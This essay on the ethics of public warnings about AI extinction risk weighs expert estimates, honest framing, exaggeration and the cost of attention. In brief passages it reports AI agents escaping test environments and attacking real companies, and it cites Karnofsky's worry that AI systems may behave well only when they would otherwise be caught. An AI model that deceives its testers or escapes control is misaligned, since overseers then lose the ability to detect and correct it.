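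Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the review's recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, though the government has not yet said what the deadline will be. It has published the review's recommendations but not its findings.

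## What an honest warning says when experts disagree

Nobody can check a warning about human extinction the way they could check a report of the Medicare breach, which had already happened when OpenAI hesitated to tell Australia about it. Experts disagree enormously about how likely extinction is, so a sincere speaker can still be wrong by a factor of ten or more. She has to decide whether the danger is probable enough to mention and how to describe it without overstating what she knows.

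### How far apart the experts are

In September 2026 the research group AI Impacts published its fourth survey of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. The group asked them how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The median in the previous survey, in 2023, was 5 percent.

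These figures need some caution. Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and they replied in December 2024, long before the incidents of 2026. The sample probably includes too few staff from the leading companies, because they now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions were asked from the "AI-doomer" perspective. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says their answers were very different from the headlines about extinction. Both surveys could be right, since a researcher may think extinction has a 10 percent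 chance and still worry more about misinformation.

Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's is 20 percent. But some of these people are estimating the chance of extinction, and others the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three of those five percentage points to AI.

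*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts in machine learning know little about the central ideas of AI safety. But people often study AI safety because they are already worried, so a worried researcher can't assume that the others would agree with her if they read more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was about 50 percent before the event began, probably in part because worried people had chosen to come. The link between knowing the arguments and fearing extinction therefore doesn't show who is right.

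Hinton described the uncertainty well in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he called a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. The two statements are consistent, and people can learn from them roughly how worried he is and that he hasn't measured the risk.

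### How probable a danger has to be

Suppose you could stop a driver to warn him about the road ahead, which would delay him by one minute. Whether that is worth his while depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, and how likely your warning is to prevent it. If *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size, *e* the chance that a warning would prevent it, and *C* the cost of warning him, the expected benefit is greater than the cost when

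*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

The lowest probability that justifies a warning is therefore *C* / (*e* × *H*). If we measure harm crudely, by the time he would lose, and assume that he will certainly heed you, the thresholds are as follows:

| Danger ahead | Time he would lose | Lowest probability that justifies a one-minute warning |
|---|---|---|
| A puncture | 2 hours | 1 in 120 |
| A broken leg | 6 weeks | about 1 in 60,000 |
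| Death | 40 years of life | about 1 in 21 million |

The threshold falls as the harm grows, so you should stop him for a small chance of death but not for a small chance of a puncture. It rises if he is unlikely to listen. If your shout had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping him, the threshold for a deadly danger would be about 1 in 21,000.

To apply the formula to extinction, suppose that eight billion people would each lose, say, forty years, and that a ten-minute conversation has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction if it would otherwise happen. The conversation is then worthwhile if the probability of extinction is greater than about 1 in 17 million. LeCun puts that probability below 1 in 10,000. Even if he meant one in a million, by the formula he should still warn his neighbours about a danger he considers negligible.

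That is a good reason to distrust the formula. It would support a ten-minute warning about almost any imaginable catastrophe, if it was big enough. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic to kill a trillion people. However little you believe him, he can always threaten more people. A reader who commented on Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, pointed out that most people have learned to ignore arguments of this form, and that many think concern about AI depends on one.

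One reply is that a probability must come from evidence about the danger. The engineer who gave the bridge a one in ten chance of collapsing had looked at it. Nobody can distinguish a 1 in 17 million chance of extinction from one in a trillion, and anyone who tried would be far more likely to have made a mistake. At such tiny probabilities, the engineer couldn't be confident that speaking would reduce the danger rather than increase it.

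The formula also covers only one warning at a time. If a thousand remote dangers each deserved ten minutes of a person's attention, hearing about them all would take her about 167 hours. Hearing about a danger therefore has to be worth more than the other things she could attend to in those ten minutes, which raises the threshold a great deal.

Nate Soares, who wrote the essay, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about AI for many years. He replied that almost nobody who has studied the subject thinks the danger is small, and that people who argue from a tiny chance do a lot of damage. Other readers objected that some informed sceptics put the chance at about 1 percent. But even that is far higher than the chance that the mugger's threat is real. We would be appalled by a surgeon who kept quiet about a 1 percent chance that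 an operation would kill the patient.

Someone with reason to believe that the chance of extinction is at least 1 percent seems to have enough grounds to mention it. Someone who sincerely agrees with LeCun has no duty to bring it up, though she should answer truthfully if asked. A probability high enough to justify telling people may still be too low to justify disruptive action. A one in ten chance that a bridge will collapse is enough reason to stop a driver for a minute, but the county might reasonably want a second inspection before closing the road for a year.

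### Five percent and ninety percent

Suppose two AI researchers, Ruth and Owen, have agreed to speak at their local library. Ruth puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent and Owen puts it at 90 percent. Both can be honest when they give these estimates, even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

Experts who disagree should begin by explaining what their numbers measure. Owen may mean that there is a 90 percent chance everyone will die *if* companies build AI far more capable than people with today's methods. If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will do this by 2040, his estimate of extinction from AI built by then is 45 percent. Ruth may think there is a 90 percent chance that governments will restrain the companies in time, and a 50 percent chance of extinction if they don't, which gives her an overall estimate of 5 percent. If her listeners hear only the 5 percent,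 they may relax and stop pressing their governments to act. If the chance of restraint then fell to 60 percent, her estimate would rise to 20 percent. Soares similarly argues that someone who expects humanity to change course should still say where the present course leads.

A rough number such as "one in twenty" tells people more than a phrase such as "meaningful risk", provided that the speaker adds that the number is a judgement. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Ruth and Owen could both truthfully say "meaningful risk", and the audience would never find out that they disagree.

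She should also give the date with the estimate, because people easily lose track of it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, for example, was for the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in the text, but the summary at the top says "this decade", which would move the end date about six years earlier.

Owen and Ruth should then give their reasons. Owen's 90 percent might depend on four steps: the AI's goals differ from what its makers intended, nobody corrects this in time, it gains enough power to defeat humanity, and it uses that power in a way that kills everyone. If the steps are equally likely, he must be about 97 percent sure of each one, given the steps before it, to reach 90 percent. If he were 80 percent sure of each, the result would be 41 percent. He should tell the audience this, because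 it shows them how confident he is and where they might disagree. Ruth should explain in the same way why she expects governments to act.

Finally, they have to describe the dissent. Owen should admit that most researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey gave far lower figures than his, and explain why he thinks they are mistaken. Ruth should mention that about a quarter of them gave 25 percent or more. Neither should claim that the experts agree. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement to the United Nations, then said that governments would ignore the "expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, rightly object that he left out a large body of contrary opinion. The statement shows that hundreds of people wanted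 extinction risk to be a priority, but not how many experts would have refused to sign it.

Westerstrand and colleagues are less convincing when they argue from the philosophy of mind that the idea of a machine more intelligent than people is confused. They acknowledge that this debate continues, and an AI might be dangerous without having a mind in their sense. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, written for volunteers who want AI development halted, attributes the danger to an AI's capabilities. It tells volunteers to emphasise uncertainty and never to say that AI *will* take over. It also suggests showing people expert polls, which is honest as long as the volunteers mention that nearly half of the researchers in the latest one put the risk below 10 percent.

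Some philosophers think Owen should lower his estimate because so many informed people disagree with him, while others think he may hold firm if he has good reason to believe those people have made a mistake. Either way, he should say whether his 90 percent already allows for other people's opinions. If every expert adjusted her estimate to match the others without saying so, the public would hear widespread agreement based on very little independent judgement.

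Owen might say, "If companies use today's methods to build AI much smarter than we are, I think there's about a nine in ten chance that it kills everyone. I can't prove that. It's my judgement, because we don't know how to give these systems the goals we want, and I doubt we'd get a second try. Most researchers think the danger is much smaller, and some think it's close to zero." This may well frighten people, but they will know what he believes, why he believes it, and that serious scientists disagree.

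### Courage and the failure of SB 1047

Soares thinks many people who fear AI, especially those who work in policy, are too cowardly to say so. By courage he means naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. One of his examples is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Owen could honestly say this, but Ruth could not, because at her estimate of 5 percent, most people in her audience are more likely to die of heart disease.

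As evidence that timid messages fail, Soares discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged the drafters to speak openly about extinction and to ask for strong regulations. They didn't take his advice, the legislature weakened the bill further, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have passed, but Soares concluded the opposite. Senator Ted Cruz complained that regulation would put America behind China, and J. D. Vance said that it would protect established companies from competitors. To Soares, these remarks showed that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to the threat of extinction. He thinks they found it suspicious that people who feared extinction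 were asking for paperwork.

Soares admits that this evidence doesn't show whether he or his friend is right, because both would have expected a failure. To learn more, someone would have to compare blunt and mild arguments for similar bills, and even then the political circumstances might differ.

His other evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Before it came out, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out that bluntness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. Praising a book is also different from voting for a law. Soares reports that some members of Congress liked the book in private, but none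 of them would yet say so publicly.

MIRI had already adopted this approach as an organisation. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, it said that it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. It rejected advice to be more diplomatic, for three reasons:

1. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach and water down in public what their staff believe in private, so there is room for someone candid.
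2. Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
3. The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full message will persuade anyone to adopt them.

All three reasons are about what works. MIRI also says it is simply telling the truth as it knows it, but it doesn't argue that the public has a claim to that truth. If an experiment showed softer messages were more likely to bring about a shutdown, the three reasons would favour them. Someone who thinks honesty or decency requires candour would still have a reason to be blunt.

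Candour also doesn't make a belief more accurate. One critic of the strategy put the chance of doom below 20 percent and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80. He complained that MIRI's arguments rely on analogies and yield no new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, so nobody can test them. Another reader replied that scientists can predict the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A third answered that climate scientists also predict the climate in 2040 and 2070. A fourth mentioned Leonardo da Vinci, who could tell from watching birds that flight was possible long before anyone could predict how people would achieve it. The bird example supports the claim that superhuman AI is possible, but gives much less reason to be confident that such AI would kill everyone.

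Owen could respond to the critic's complaint by adding predictions to his talk. If he is 90 percent sure of disaster, he should try to say what he expects to see in the next few years if he is right, and what would make him less worried. People could then judge him by more than his sincerity. He should choose predictions that his opponents dispute beforehand, since both sides can usually explain an event afterwards, as they did when AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026.

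### Talking about jobs and children instead

Other campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble relating to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, and using the resulting public pressure to win broader rules that would also reduce the worst risks.

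A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested eighteen short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which gave the most and the least compelling reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

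The mental health theme scored worse than the paper's general advice would suggest. People disliked one of its messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, and without that message the theme's average score was zero. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. So even jobs, the winning theme, may not get many people to act.

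The paper also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). It found that 57 percent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. But the paper says that in various polls about 60 percent worry about losing control of AI. In the same month as the message test, a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults found that 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Americans apparently don't dismiss the idea of extinction, but they may find it a poor reason to sign a petition, perhaps because they can't see how a signature would help.

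The message test measured which messages people preferred, without requiring anyone to sign anything. Three sentences can't represent every way of talking about extinction, and the authors acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI. The results may also be out of date. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk in September 2026, after the warnings from industry insiders. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026) suggests that people may remember that summer as the time when such fears entered public consciousness. If extinction seemed too remote in 2025 because people had no experience of AI escaping control, news of AI agents attacking real companies could have changed that.

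Even if the results still hold, a campaigner who uses them to get signatures may leave her audience with the wrong idea of the danger. Holden Karnofsky, who has written a series of essays on the risks of advanced AI, worries about this. He thinks that "AI could harm society" is too easy to agree with to be much use, and wants people to understand the central problems in as much detail as they can. In one of his examples, you try to convince a friend that AI will be powerful and that it will be dangerous to rush. She accepts only the first point, because it is easier to grasp, and goes off to help her own country build powerful AI as fast as possible.

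Karnofsky especially wants people to understand that an AI might learn to behave well only when it would otherwise be caught. Fewer bad incidents could then mean that AI systems had become safer, or just that they had become better at hiding what they do. A parent who knows AI risk only as chatbots that upset teenagers would be relieved when the chatbots became polite, and wouldn't think to ask whether the tests could detect deception.

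A lay person can say in one sentence that some experts worry about AI systems that behave well during tests and differently afterwards. This is more useful than a remark about killer robots, though a proper explanation takes time and few people can give one in casual conversation.

### When emphasis is fair

Every speaker leaves things out, and a campaigner who fears that AI will cause extinction may fairly give a whole talk about another of its risks. She might speak to parents at a school about chatbots and self-harm, and ask them to sign a petition for age checks. She thinks the danger to children is real and that age checks would reduce it. The parents learn something true about a danger to their families, and they know what they are signing. She doesn't have to mention extinction unless someone asks what worries her most about AI.

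Suppose the petition instead calls on the government to test the most powerful AI systems before release. She thinks testing would do less for children than age checks, but she prefers it because it might prevent an AI from escaping human control. If she tells the parents it is the best way to protect their children, she misleads them about both the petition and her reasons. She could instead tell them, "It would help your children a bit, but I mainly want it because I'm afraid of losing control of these systems." If some parents then refuse to sign, she loses only signatures that depended on their misunderstanding.

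Trippenbach and colleagues ask communicators to deliberately link everyday harms to broader reforms. A campaigner can do that honestly if she tells people about the link. For example, she could inform people about two dangers at once by saying that independent testing could catch both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a system that helps make weapons.

Their advice about vivid stories is more troubling. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so reports of one boy's suicide may make such deaths seem more frequent than they are. They then recommend vivid stories about present harms "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who tells such a story because she expects people to overestimate the danger is misleading them, even if every word is true. She can avoid this by also telling them how rare such deaths are, or that nobody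 knows.

### Exaggerating for a good end

Ruth could go further and tell the library audience that extinction risk is 50 percent. She believes it is 5 percent but thinks that figure will bore them. If the higher figure made a good law even slightly more likely, the expected number of lives saved might be enormous. Someone who thinks only results matter can't dismiss this argument just because Ruth would be lying.

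Ruth might also argue that exaggeration would make people's beliefs more accurate. If listeners automatically halve whatever a campaigner tells them, she would have to say 10 percent to leave them believing 5. But some people in the room will take her at her word and believe 10. Those who discover the trick will start dividing by four, so she or the next speaker will have to say 20. Doubling wouldn't work for Owen at all, because his 90 percent would become more than 100.

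A stronger objection is that Ruth might be wrong about AI. Her case for lying depends on her estimate and on her view of which law would help, and experts dispute both. If she states her honest figure and her reasons, other people can find her mistakes, which matters more as the stakes rise. If she gives a false figure, they will examine an argument she doesn't believe instead of her real one.

If Ruth invented a figure for the risk, she would also be making other people's decisions for them. A man in the audience who hopes AI will cure his daughter might accept a 5 percent risk but not a 50 percent one. If he votes to halt AI development because of her invented figure, she has led him to vote against his own judgement.

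Exaggeration is easiest to excuse in an emergency. If you are fairly sure that a bridge has a gap and a car is ten metres from it, you may shout "The bridge is out!" because you have no time to explain your doubts. The driver will probably thank you even if you are wrong, and you can explain yourself as soon as he has stopped. You could also just shout "Stop!", which makes no claim. Ruth has an hour at the library and can come back next month, so there is time to explain the doubts to her.

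## What a warning costs in public attention

If sixty people come to Ruth's hour-long talk at the library, they spend sixty hours between them, while she spends one, plus her preparation. They at least chose to come. Someone who gets a warning on her phone, or from her uncle at dinner, has already given it some of her attention before she knows what it is about.

Hearing a warning uses up a person's time and concern, and she has a limited supply of both. A thousand campaigners who each wanted one minute of her day would fill all her waking hours, even if every subject deserved its minute. None of the campaigners would notice the problem, because the burden falls on the listener.

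### Eight billion minutes

A one-minute warning about AI sent to everyone on Earth would take up eight billion minutes of attention, or about 133 million hours. At about 2,000 hours a year, that equals some 67,000 years of full-time work, or the entire careers of nearly 1,700 people.

A fair comparison has to count the message's benefits as well as the eight billion minutes it takes. By the earlier calculation about the driver, a death takes away about 21 million minutes of life, so eight billion minutes equal about 380 deaths. The message is worth sending if it saves more than 380 people on average. For a single listener, as for the driver, the minute must reduce her chance of dying by more than 1 in 21 million. The two conditions are equivalent, because multiplying the second by eight billion gives the first. The formula is no more reliable at tiny probabilities than it was before, but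 it shows that a huge total of minutes is not by itself an objection to sending the message.

Whether a warning seems justified can depend on whether we add up everyone's lost minutes or consider each person's loss separately, because listeners differ. Some already know about the danger, and others are too ill to act on the news, so they lose a minute and gain nothing. Someone who adds up all the minutes will accept this if other people gain enough. Scanlon would instead ask whether any one person has a serious complaint. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he imagines that heavy equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, a man in a television station, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because their small losses don't add up to something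 worse than his pain. On this view, we should consider the minute each person loses rather than the total of 67,000 working years, and a man who learned nothing from the warning can hardly complain if his neighbour needed to hear it.

A listener could reasonably complain about the fiftieth warning, though, because minutes add up within one life. Someone who gets ten one-minute warnings a day loses about sixty hours a year. The total time one person spends on warnings therefore matters most morally, but the worldwide total is still a good reason to be brief. If an hour's editing cuts the message from two minutes to one, it saves 67,000 working years worldwide without leaving any listener worse off.

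In an ordinary rescue, the rescuer makes the sacrifice. Singer's passer-by muddies his own clothes, and he can decide to give up much more than morality demands. A person who warns the public mostly takes up other people's time, so she can't show that a warning demands little by pointing out that it demands almost nothing of her. But her listeners also benefit, because they learn of a danger to themselves. The driver at the bridge would gladly have given up a minute to hear the shout. A speaker who can't ask people's permission first can consider whether they would give it afterwards, and can let them go when they have heard enough.

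### What people might otherwise be thinking about

Besides taking people's time, a warning may push aside a problem that matters more than a lost minute. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) retells a Buddhist story about a hare that was lying under a palm tree when a fruit fell on its head. The hare thought the world was ending and ran away, and the other animals followed. They would all have run into the sea and drowned if a lion hadn't stopped them.

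Jecker and her colleagues, who are bioethicists, accept that extinction risk from AI deserves serious attention. Their complaint is that it gets too large a share. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Extinction makes headlines, so people give it more weight than it deserves, especially as nobody has statistics to check it against.
2. Attention that people give to extinction is attention they don't give to other things.
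3. The neglected subjects include harms that AI already does, such as biased hiring and misinformation, as well as other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and drug-resistant infections. They also include AI's benefits, such as two new antibiotics that it helped to find.
4. Present harms often fall on people who are already at a disadvantage, while the technology leaders who dominate the debate have money at stake in it.
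5. So the public debate should give these other subjects more room.

In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Nancy Jecker said most people in the technology industry don't have to worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan.

The paper is least convincing on other threats to humanity. Jecker and her colleagues think it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. They assume that those dangers are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's existence, an assumption they call plausible but don't defend. Even if they are right, governments could remove the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons.

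The second step is a claim about how people behave, and the paper contains little evidence for it. It does cite a 2023 poll in which the journal *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research. 69 percent said AI tools could make scientists rely on patterns they don't understand, and 55 percent said the tools could make fraud easier. But extinction was widely covered in the news that year, so scientists were evidently still aware of the nearer problems.

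Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea directly. Between February and June 2024, they ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

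This is how the extinction headlines changed the ratings that bear most on distraction:

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

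\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, without consistently making them care less about present harms. In the first study, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after correction and didn't recur in the third and largest study.

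But participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while the time they can give to either is limited. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, an overview from 2026, similarly says that the experiments count against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. Hoes herself said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", in a University of Zurich press release.

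### Running out of attention before running out of worry

Elke Weber, a psychologist at Princeton, developed the theory that people have a *finite pool of worry*, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of this because it gave almost everyone a new worry at the same time.

Oleg Smirnov, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, studied tweets about climate change from before and during the pandemic, according to TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) reports that these tweets became less negative, less fearful and less angry as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. Smirnov took this as support for Weber's theory. But different people may have tweeted about the climate in 2020 than in 2019,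 and the most anxious may have been tweeting about the virus instead.

Surveys give a different picture. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues questioned 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen, and participants thought climate change was a bigger threat than the virus. In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber herself, found that attention to climate change and terrorism fell during the pandemic but worry about them did not. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, a later analysis of nearly 24 million tweets, acknowledges that survey research seems to favour the theory of a finite pool of attention over that of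 a finite pool of worry.

If that is right, Jecker could be correct about attention even though Hoes and Gilardi are correct about worry. Members of a parliamentary committee who spend their only free afternoon on extinction may care about biased hiring as much as before, but they have done nothing about it. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with topics related to extinction risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness.

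It is less clear whether this happens in politics generally. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, report critics' view that bills such as California's SB 1047 steered American debate away from present problems and towards speculative ones. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same bill, because Governor Newsom vetoed it but signed several others on present problems such as deepfakes. They add that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that online searches for AI ethics grew or held steady while extinction was in the news. They also think it natural for an international meeting such as the summit to concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution.

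Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported, but concede that it may sometimes be true. People who worry about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, which people who worry about extinction may think useless. The evidence so far, mostly a few laws and some search statistics, makes a large displacement of attention unlikely, but a small one could easily go unnoticed.

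One worry about AI can also draw attention to another, as the title of the forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* suggests. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) gives an example. An American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm estimated need from past medical costs, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan think the same inability to make AI do what we intend could lead to extinction once systems are far more powerful. A speaker who explains this shared problem informs people about both dangers at once.

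A warning about AI can take attention away from other problems. A school that gives its only free assembly to AI, for example, can't use it for road safety. Whether to warn at all therefore sometimes depends on what the warning would replace. A remark to a neighbour replaces only small talk, but someone who asks for a committee's only hearing should find out what else the committee would have discussed.

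### When the tornado doesn't come

On average, three out of four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a 2009 paper by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

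Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached a different conclusion using four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. They matched people's answers to the record of warnings in their counties. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken shelter or other precautions. People knew little about how often their local warnings were wrong, and generally thought them more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take precautions, perhaps because people who follow the warnings closely also notice the mistakes.

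The two studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but couldn't see what the victims had done. Lim and colleagues asked people what they had done, so their surveys left out anyone who had died in a tornado. The surveys also included few people from places with reliable warnings, since nearly nine in ten warnings were false in the average participant's county. Lim and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 804 people in which the actual false-alarm rate did predict precautions, though it didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were. On balance, false alarms probably do some harm, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, since many Americans still take shelter when warned even though the warnings are usually wrong.

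People take shelter partly because it takes so little time, and someone who wants them to accept expensive precautions against AI can't count on the same patience. A weather forecaster also regains trust whenever a tornado arrives as predicted, but if a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to trust the speaker more. This gives Owen another reason to tell his library audience what he expects in the next few years, since they could see some of those predictions come true.

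An honest warning may also look false afterwards. Jurkovic gave about even odds that people would still be in charge in January 2031, even without a slowdown. If they are, many will say his warning was wrong. A warning of a 10 percent risk, if the figure is right, will look like a false alarm nine times out of ten. People may then also distrust those who never made the prediction, including an engineer who has just found a dangerous fault in a real system.

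None of this is a good reason to keep quiet. Lim and colleagues cite other research in which missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced trust in the National Weather Service. People would have even more reason to distrust AI experts who had seen an accident coming and said nothing. The risk of a false alarm mainly affects how strongly to warn. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening should say "one in ten" and use an emergency tone only if there is evidence of an emergency.

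### The sirens in Joplin

People can also stop listening when every warning they hear is true. A pill leaflet may correctly list forty side effects, so many that a patient stops reading before she reaches the one that matters to her, which her doctor could have told her about in ten seconds.

On 22 May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. The sirens had sounded in good time, but when the National Weather Service interviewed residents afterwards, it found that most had not gone straight to shelter. Sirens were familiar in Joplin, and many people waited for something more convincing, such as a report on television or the sight of the storm. Lim and colleagues cite a separate study of the tornado, which found that frequent false alarms may have affected whether people responded. This link is uncertain because survivors can easily misremember the reasons for their decisions.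 Still, a resident who had heard the siren many times and come to no harm had little reason to treat this one differently.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings. It quotes Simmons, who saw merit in having fewer false alarms, but forecasters now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. In their 2009 paper, Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and late warnings affect casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives just by trading one for the other. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a recent study of the subject, told Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that a lot of research hints that too many false alarms make people reluctant to respond. She also said that warnings that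 get people to evacuate are becoming more important as the climate changes.

Officials in Joplin could decide to sound the sirens less often, but nobody can limit warnings about AI that way, because thousands of people give them independently. Each person adds only a little to the excess of warnings, so no one person's silence would make a difference. But people can combine their warnings, as about 400 scientists did in October 2026 when they wrote one letter calling for an international body. Their letter takes no longer to read than a letter from one scientist and is more persuasive. People who warn about AI can also save their most urgent language for news that changes what the public should do, so that the public doesn't get used to hearing it.

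The risk of over-warning therefore matters mostly for deciding how often to speak and whether to join an existing warning instead of starting another. It is a very weak reason for a lay person not to warn her sister about AI once, if her sister avoids the news and has never heard the warning from anyone she trusts.

### When one more warning is not worth a minute

A campaigner who plans another national warning about AI could first test it by sending it to a random half of forty towns. A month later, she could ask people in all forty what they know about AI risk, whether they have done anything about it, and how much time or money they have given to other causes. She could then give everyone important news about AI and compare how many people in each half read it.

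A further warning isn't worth the attention it takes if the people who receive it learn no more and act no differently than those who don't. Nor is it worth it if they learn a little but become much less willing to read later news, or neglect something more important. If they learn something useful and lose only a minute, the warning is probably worth it, even if few of them become activists.

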